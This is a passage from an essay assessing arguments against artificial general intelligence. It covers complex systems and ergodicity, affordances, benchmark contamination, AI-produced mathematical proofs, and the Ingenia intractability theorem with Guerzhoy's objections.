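Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, and the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features they give in his review of the book for Philosophie.ch. A complex system gains and loses parts over time, and its parts affect one another in different ways depending on what they are. All four basic physical forces may be at work in it. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, a term explained below. The weather and the stock market are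 complex systems. A model is "adequate" if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand.

Fjelland describes one of the book's examples, which is how long to pause in a conversation. The right length differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party, and depends on the other person's mood and whether they have just looked at their phone. An equation for the pause would have to account for the whole situation.

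#### Ergodicity

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Suppose X is something we can measure about a system, such as the number a die shows. We can average X over a long time in one system, or average it over many copies of the system at one moment. For an ergodic system these averages agree:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time, and the right side is the average over all the copies. One fair die rolled ten thousand times averages about 3.5, and so do ten thousand dice rolled once each.

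In mathematics, a system is ergodic if it cannot be divided into separate regions, each with a nonzero probability of containing the system, that it never leaves once inside. A process that is not ergodic is drawing one coin from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, then tossing that coin repeatedly. Across the whole bag, half of all tosses land heads, but any single coin lands heads every time or never, so a person who tossed one coin for a lifetime would learn nothing about the others.

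Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from Ole Peters. A player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses. One win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so her growth factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949. She loses about 5% a round.

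If everyone starts with £100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge any one player's likely result.

This example also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Ergodicity also depends on what one measures. Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, but the factor by which it changes each round is ergodic. Anyone who records one player's results for long enough will find that the factor is 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 the rest, and can work out everything else about the game from that. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. Their argument must then depend mostly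 on the other features of complex systems, because non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling.

#### What this has to do with machine learning

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on a set of examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Statistical theory gives reasons to expect a model that does well on enough examples to do well on new ones, but only if the new ones come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing. They conclude that the situations in which a model is used will always differ from those it was trained on, so doing well in training doesn't guarantee that it will do well in use.

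They are right that the guarantee is lost, but a model without a guarantee may still succeed. When Covid-19 appeared, doctors had never seen a case, but what they had learned from other diseases helped them treat it. The theory does not determine in advance how well a trained system will cope with new conditions, which depends on what the system has learned and how the conditions have changed.

### Their objections to the argument from physics

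Defenders of AGI often answer that, by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections.

They point out that nobody has proved the principle, and they think physics gives it little support, because physicists have good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. But the case for AGI needs only a weaker claim about brains. Gaps in physicists' current models are also not evidence that brains do something no computer could simulate.

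They also object that the principle helps only someone who already knows the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Nobody could measure all that, so this is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle. It also limits their conclusion, because they say only that nobody can obtain this knowledge, not that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once the system is known. On this argument, AGI is infeasible but not impossible in principle, though they call it mathematically impossible.

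Finally, they argue that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But the original brain also follows one path and cannot predict its environment, yet the person is still intelligent. A simulation that coped equally well would be as intelligent.

Another common answer to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy. They reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. Both points are correct. The theorem removes one possible obstacle to AGI but is not evidence that anyone will overcome the others.

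### Whether a machine has to model the brain

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) questions the second step of the argument. He points out that the claim that nobody can model a complex system could mean either that no known mathematics is good enough or that no mathematics ever could be. The evidence given supports the weaker claim, but the conclusion needs the stronger one.

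A proof of the stronger claim would have to resemble Turing's result about the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. The book argues instead that success would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and cites physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled that out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, but that their descendants invented it.

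Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. A self-driving car has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which is a much lower standard than having none. People act on partial and often mistaken models of the world, and would be overwhelmed if they tried to take in everything. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection, and that nobody knows how to model intelligence at any level of exactness. This states their position more fairly, but it is again a weaker claim than that intelligence cannot be modelled.

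The argument also assumes that engineers have to model the system that produces human intelligence. Rapaport compares this to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. An engineer who wants a machine to translate as well as a person needs it to produce good translations, and may not care whether anything in it resembles a translator's brain.

In a related argument, Simon notes that meteorologists cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, even if nobody could copy a particular person's brain closely enough to predict what that person will say, someone might still build another system with human-level intelligence. Rough approximations can also be good enough for very demanding work. Simon's example is NASA's DART mission, which hit an asteroid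 in 2022 even though the motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general exact solution.

Engineers also do not have to understand a complex system fully before they build it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) remarks that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time". Training a neural network is a good example. Simon argues that training has several of the features in Landgrebe and Smith's list, including non-ergodicity, since a network can get stuck in one of many possible states and never reach the others.

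Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond well to a new situation without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. The hardest question for them is how the brain does this, because it comes from a limited past. Neither its owner's life nor the evolution of her ancestors included the new situations it faces. If a limited past can prepare a brain for new situations, a machine's limited training data do not show that it must fail. Landgrebe and Smith may think that brains do more than learn from the past, but they would have to say what else brains do and why no machine could do it.

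### Finding new uses for things

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a biological argument about what machines cannot do. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. For instance, a step lets a creature climb, and a locked door stops it from entering.

Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. People make it to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance, and that one use does not follow logically from another. They claim that an algorithm can only derive what is already implicit in the categories its designers gave it, so it cannot discover a truly new use. They conclude that no algorithm can have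 general intelligence, because general intelligence requires such discoveries.

Roli and colleagues trace this limit to algorithms having no goals of their own. An organism has to keep maintaining itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and that gives it goals. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops this contrast between living things, which make themselves, and programs, which do not. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replies that the internal history Roli and colleagues say machines lack is just memory, which language models have. This reply overlooks that they mean a body that keeps itself going, not only a record of the past.

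The more serious difficulty is that the argument infers that no algorithm can find an object's uses from the fact that nobody can list them. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, but a program with a vocabulary and a grammar can produce ones that nobody has written before. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out the coconut trick if it knew that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break brittle things, and that coconuts are brittle. They do not count this as discovery, because the answer was implicit in what the program knew. But by that standard, Betty the crow may not have discovered anything when she bent a wire into a hook, since she may have worked it out from what she already knew about wire.

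They also consider the objection that people might be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing. They answer that their account explains more about living things. That may be true, but an imitation that did everything a person can do would still be an AGI. They limit their conclusion to the present algorithmic approach and leave open that engineers might build something suitable out of living cells.

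Researchers have tested language models on improvisation with objects. *MacGyver* (2023) contains 1,683 problems that call for using an object in an unusual way, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a larger set of tasks that required choosing an object and identifying which part of it would work and why. A key, for example, can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to get the part and its properties right. Increasing model size soon stopped improving results much, and models that were good at logic were not reliably good at these tasks.

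These results do not fully support either side. The models showed some ability to improvise, which Roli and colleagues' argument would not lead one to expect, but they were poor at the physical detail, and newer models may do better. The test also cannot settle the dispute, because Qian and colleagues generated the tasks from a database of more than 150,000 uses, so every correct answer was one that a person or program had already listed.

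### Contaminated benchmarks

People who expect AGI often cite rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores reflect contamination, where the problems or their answers were in the training data. A model might then score well by recalling them.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that require a model to fix faults in publicly available software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) confirms much of the charge. OpenAI questioned its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the test, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth about six percentage points on the test. In one, the hidden tests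 required a setting that the problem never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

The audit also found errors that lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Some tests rejected working solutions for not using a function name that the problem never specified.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast scores above 70% on this benchmark with scores of about 23% on a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, when it was released. They grant that the newer tasks are harder, which explains part of the gap. But the lower figure is now out of date. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

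That second figure is unreliable too, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80% must be passing some broken ones, perhaps because some tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. OpenAI has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark.

So the charge is partly right, and a high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith say that the audits weaken the empirical case for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible. They predict, however, that when tests are properly renewed, machines will fail on material that was absent from their training.

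### The mathematical results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of that prediction because they have no published answers to remember. AI systems solved several famous ones in 2026.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

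In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

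The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, in 17 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude on it, guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Contamination cannot explain these results. The models were surely trained on a lot of related mathematics, and their proofs may combine known techniques in new ways, but most human proofs do too. The results are also hard to reconcile with Roli and colleagues' claim that mathematical discovery depends on insights no algorithm can have. They could reply that Alpöge supplied the insights for the Riemann hypothesis, but that would not explain what Claude did after overtaking Alpöge.

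Companies announce their successes more readily than their failures, so three famous proofs do not show how often such attempts work. A broader count suggests that the proofs were not flukes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

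These proofs are strong evidence that trained systems can reason well beyond the examples they have seen, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because mathematics is unusually well suited to machines. Its rules don't change while someone is working on a problem, and a program like Lean can reject a faulty proof at once, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts with little harm. Nurses and diplomats have no such checker for their work and may get only one attempt.

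Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of these proofs and keep their main argument. They could argue that mathematics is a system with explicit rules, which they never denied computers can handle. But they would have to give up the broader prediction that machines fail on whatever was absent from their training. The narrower claim, that machines will fail where conditions keep changing, needs a different kind of test, such as running a small business for a year while its customers, suppliers and competitors change their behaviour.

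## Whether learning human cognition from data is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody can model human intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues, by contrast, accept computationalism, and therefore that some program behaves as people do, but they deny that anyone could find such a program by training a system on examples of human behaviour. They present this as a mathematical theorem, and infer from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of a mind.

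A theorem of this kind would be stronger evidence than the arguments about complex systems, because it would cover learning methods not yet invented. It would not affect the argument from brains and evolution, since it concerns feasibility rather than possibility in principle.

### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Sorting a list of n names by the simplest methods takes about n² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If no such method exists, the problem is intractable.

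For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years.

3-SAT is the standard example of a problem that seems intractable. In one version, a host chooses among n possible guests, subject to conditions such as "invite Anna, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla". Each condition lists three options, and the host must meet at least one of them. The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every condition. A proposed list is quick to check, but there are 2ⁿ possible lists, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

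NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as 3-SAT, for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is also NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. This open question is called P versus NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

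NP-hardness applies to a whole class of cases, some of which may be easy. For example, if every condition lists only two options, the host can use a fast method.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia receives samples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that behaves approximately as people do.

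To make this exact, they write each situation as a string of n zeros and ones. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia also has a limit K on the length of the program, which represents the available computer memory. With probability at least δ(n), Ingenia must find a program of length K or less, for an algorithm A, such that

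Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them in any given situation, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to beat that by ε(n).

That margin can be tiny. Both δ(n) and ε(n) need only be "non-negligible", which means that for some fixed power d they stay above 1/n^d once n is large enough. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, that threshold is one in a million. Ingenia can therefore fail on almost every attempt, and the program need only be very slightly better than guessing for an attempt to count as a success.

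Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. Ingenia's data contain no errors or irrelevant details, whereas companies train their models largely on text scraped from the internet. Ingenia may also use any learning method, present or future, and knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as this idealised one.

They also let Ingenia consider only programs that run in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding a program that thinks, not in the thinking itself. Jerry Fodor's older argument was about thinking itself. He held that human-level cognition requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs are relevant when something changes, and in its general form that problem is intractable. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language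 Model Skepticism*, points out that Fodor did not claim people always solve it exactly, so the argument shows at most that human-level cognition *may* be intractable. Brains think fast enough to cross a road, which counts against the claim that thinking is intractable but not against the claim that learning human cognition from data is intractable.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve another problem, one already known to be hard. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

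- **Perfect:** some fast program of length k or less predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of length k or less, however slow, predicts y correctly with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case is tiny. With n = 10,000 and c = ½, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The solver has to determine which case holds.

This sounds easy, because the cases are so different. But there are about 2ᵏ programs to consider, and in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that the problem is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

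1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run M on samples from this distribution to get a program.
4. Test the program on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
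5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
6. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "Perfect". Otherwise answer "Chance".

In the Perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has at least a small probability of finding one that beats guessing. If that probability is 1 in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In the Chance case no program beats guessing, and one that only guesses would almost never score 51% on 100,000 fresh samples, so the test in step 4 can distinguish the two cases. Smaller margins need more samples, but the number grows only polynomially.

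The whole procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues regard that as a contradiction and conclude that M cannot exist. They call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

Strictly, it is a contradiction only under an unproved assumption. The procedure relies on random samples and has a small chance of giving the wrong answer. BPP is the class of problems that such procedures can solve in polynomial time, so the theorem assumes that some problems in NP are not in BPP (NP ⊄ BPP). This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, because they could differ even if every problem in NP had a fast randomised method. Nearly all computer scientists would accept both assumptions, but neither has been proved, so "formally proved" has to mean "proved if NP ⊄ BPP".

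### Inevitability and "decoys"

The first of van Rooij and colleagues' two main conclusions is that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who says the search for AGI is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have a tractable procedure for finding it, and the theorem shows that no such procedure exists.

The second concerns existing systems. Engineers produce these either by fast procedures or by stopping slow ones early, so they cannot have solved Ingenia's problem. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the systems must be wrong in "exponentially many situations", however impressive they look, and call them "decoys". They say that if a system seems very human-like, nobody has tested it critically enough, and they cite several apparent successes that failed stricter tests.

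They apply the same reasoning to single capacities such as language, perception and reasoning, because each must work in an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build the capacities separately and then join them, because if both steps were tractable, building the whole would be too.

The claim about decoys does not follow even if the theorem is sound. The theorem concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as n increases without limit, and "non-negligible" has a meaning only for sufficiently large n, so the standard does not apply to a particular system that handles situations up to some fixed size. Existing systems easily meet an informal version of the standard. For example, a language model's answer to "What is the capital of France?" is far more likely than a random string of letters to be one a person might give.

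The word "decoy" also combines two complaints, that a system is a bad model of the human mind and that it lacks human abilities. Van Rooij and colleagues are cognitive scientists, and they mainly worry that psychologists will take these systems for models of the mind. They also deny that building a mind would be enough to explain it. But a system can prove theorems even if it is a bad model of a human mathematician.

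### Guerzhoy's objection

The most damaging criticism, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that D has two meanings in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and M has to work on it. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail on those other distributions. In that case step 3 produces nothing useful, and there is no contradiction.

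The appendix to the original paper does require M to work "regardless of the distribution", which makes the proof valid. But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning any pattern at all from examples, and the theorem shows only that some patterns a fast program can produce are not learnable. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and what people say mostly obeys the grammar of some language. Guerzhoy compares treating it as arbitrary to declaring one particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-hard. That particular problem might have only two options in each condition, which would make it easy.

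#### The same proof applied to photographs

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out something that has already been done. The argument uses no fact about people, so we can replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". The same steps then imply that nobody can train a computer to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one to do this in 2012.

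The argument would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is obviously possible. Guerzhoy offers this simpler task because a defender of the argument could say that classifying ImageNet is intractable and that the three somehow managed it anyway.

This also undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Her task is easier than real engineering because she has perfect data and a generous standard of success, but harder because she must cope with every possible distribution. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

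#### Attempts to repair the proof

Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes very little. A computer can quickly generate things that don't look much like human behavior, such as ungrammatical gibberish or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

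To repair the proof directly, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Nobody has such a definition, and it is difficult to imagine what one would look like.

Another way to argue for intractability would be to find a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, so perhaps some records of what they do are unlearnable. Guerzhoy has several doubts about this. People have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become much easier if the data include this written working. If the data leave out a secret key, no method could predict the encrypted message, but neither could a human onlooker, and we don't consider the onlooker less intelligent for that. People may also carry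 out only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones, in which case a learner could find code for them in its training data.

#### Inductive bias

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preferences that lead a learning method to some solutions rather than others. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods perform equally well on average over all possible patterns, but some are much better than others for a particular kind of pattern.

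The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture. Once it has learned to recognise an ear in one corner, it can recognise an ear in any other. This suits photographs, where objects can appear anywhere, but it would be of little use if someone had shuffled the pixels.

A search with the right bias could therefore succeed even if a blind search for a human-like program is hopeless. Guerzhoy acknowledges that people may never discover the right biases for AGI. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour can't be learned, not that he has shown it can be.

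His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* presents a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, which repeats the claim of intractability without answering him. They may have an answer, but it would need to be mathematical because the disputed step is.

### The limit on program length

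Hirahara's own remarks suggest a problem separate from Guerzhoy's. In the hard cases Hirahara constructs, a simple rule determines y from whether the number of 1s at certain positions in the string x is odd or even. Given enough samples, Gaussian elimination, the ordinary method for solving simultaneous linear equations, can find a rule of this kind that fits them. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether the rule can be written as a very short program.

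Writing out the full rule takes about n bits, because it must specify whether to count each of the n positions. A learner allowed a program slightly longer than that would have no difficulty with Hirahara's cases. The difficulty comes from the limit k, which becomes Ingenia's limit K.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia can always buy more memory. But their proof depends on cases in which K is too small to hold the plain rule, and more memory would solve those cases. Engineers who train networks with many billions of parameters don't face so tight a limit. They would like smaller models, which are cheaper to run, but a system would still count as an AGI even if a shorter program could have done the same.

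Some hardness results do not depend on program length, but they rest on different assumptions. The output of a secure cipher looks random to anyone without the key, so nobody can learn to predict it from samples, even though a short program containing the key predicts it perfectly. If secure ciphers exist, some patterns are unlearnable at any program length a learner could practically use. Researchers have tried for decades to derive the same conclusion from NP-hardness, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) reports that the connection "remains elusive". Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that certain standard types of reduction cannot establish this connection unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

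Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore restate their theorem without the limit K by assuming that secure ciphers exist. Guerzhoy's objection would still apply, because a cipher's output is not typical human behaviour.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up to situations of human-level complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, but NP-hardness does not imply this. Even if NP ⊄ BPP, it implies only that the running time eventually grows faster than every fixed power of n, and such growth can be much slower than 2ⁿ. For example, a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is not polynomial, but for n = 100 it would take about five hours on a computer that would need 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. For n = 1,000 it would also take trillions of years, so whether the time is astronomical depends on the size of real situations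 as well as the growth rate.

Until recently, people who wanted to make a stronger claim could appeal to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(an) steps in the worst case, for some constant a greater than zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than 2^(an) for any such constant. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed the result on their blog that week in "The Exponential Time Refutation", and Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

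The new algorithm does not make large problems easy. Aaronson's formula, taken at face value, gives a number of steps more than 100,000 digits long for a problem with a million variables. P versus NP is still open, every NP-hard problem is still NP-hard, and the Ingenia Theorem does not depend on the hypothesis. But the algorithm does remove the usual reason for treating "NP-hard" as if it meant "takes exponential time".

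Even when the hypothesis stood, it would have given a weaker bound on learning than on 3-SAT, because reductions usually make problems bigger. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a learning problem of size N = n³, then a bound of 2^(an) for 3-SAT becomes only 2^(a∛N) for learning, which is much less than exponential in N.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in the field depended, is also a small reason for caution about unproved assumptions in general. The new algorithm gives no reason to think that NP ⊄ BPP is false too, but anyone who was almost certain of it because experts believe it should now be slightly less certain.

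Guerzhoy's 2026 paper gives a different reason for doubt, based on evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. In the second case, an observation selection effect may hide from us how unlikely the event was. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely event.

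A simpler answer is that human existence is no evidence that P equals NP, because evolution had to produce only one kind of intelligent creature, and NP-hardness limits only methods that must succeed in every case. But van Rooij and colleagues cannot use this answer without giving up their conclusion, because engineers trying to build an AGI also have only one case to solve, and it may be an easy one.

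### What the theorem rules out

*10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, claims that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI or human abilities, because its results mostly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem. The objection about every case is fair, and Guerzhoy makes the same point. But the Ingenia Theorem covers randomised methods, so the objection about deterministic ones does not apply here. The general claim is also too strong. Banks encrypt payments because they expect that nobody, human or machine, will learn to read the messages by collecting enough of them, and that expectation rests partly on complexity theory.

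The Ingenia Theorem shows that, if NP ⊄ BPP, no fast method can learn from samples every pattern that a short, fast program predicts perfectly. Learning a pattern here only requires finding a program within the same length limit that predicts it at least slightly better than guessing. This refutes the argument that AGI must come because a powerful enough learner can learn anything from enough data. The argument needs a further premise, that human abilities have a kind of structure that the available methods can exploit.

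Whether human cognitive abilities have structure that makes them learnable from data is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Language models have learned grammar, programming and a great deal of mathematics from examples and practice, so those abilities must have such structure. Other abilities may not. Missing data could also be an obstacle, though one unrelated to NP-hardness. A nurse's judgement that a patient is about to get worse may depend on cues that no one has ever recorded, and a machine cannot learn a pattern from data that do not contain it. Recording more of those cues might remove this obstacle.

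## Whether building intelligence requires understanding it

Language models learned English grammar without anyone programming its rules into them. In 2011, before those models existed, many people expected that engineers would need a theory of the mind to build one. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT Technology Review. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machines smarter than people would start to change the world too fast for anyone to foresee. Allen and Greaves accepted that this might happen eventually, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

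### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves begin by pointing out that faster computers are not enough, because somebody also has to produce more capable software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the rest of their argument as a choice between three ways of getting it:

1. Scientists come to understand the brain in detail, and engineers write software based on what they learn.
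2. Someone copies a brain.
3. Engineers create something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

They thought all three unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, and new discoveries often make researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. Copying a brain takes more than a good scan, because one also has to know how the parts work together. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses, they compare this to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than an anatomical diagram for the same reason. AI research also did not seem to be speeding up.

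Their argument rests on what they call the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so each advance takes more work than the last. Suppose each layer of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before, and a field's resources double every ten years. The field then completes one layer per decade, so its progress stays steady even though its resources grow exponentially.

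AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves give no measure of how far brain science or AI had to go, or of how fast either was moving. Without such measures, the claims that progress is slow and the goal is far off are not enough to establish a date later than 2045.

It also matters whether understanding cognition is one of three routes to AGI or a requirement for all three. The page *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves making the stronger claim: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". If they are right, ignorance about the mind is a direct obstacle to AGI. Lincoln Cannon (2011) disagreed that same week in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Whether it does depends on how much a scan has to capture.

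### Kurzweil's estimate from the genome

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the exchange. He compared technological progress to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable although the path of each particle is not. He also argued that the brain is simpler than Allen thought. If every neural circuit were unique, he said, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take roughly 460 trillion bytes, which is consistent with his estimate.

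But the brain grows from a genome, which is far smaller. Kurzweil had given the sum in 2010:

- The genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 6 billion bits. That is 750 million bytes, which he rounds up to 800 million.
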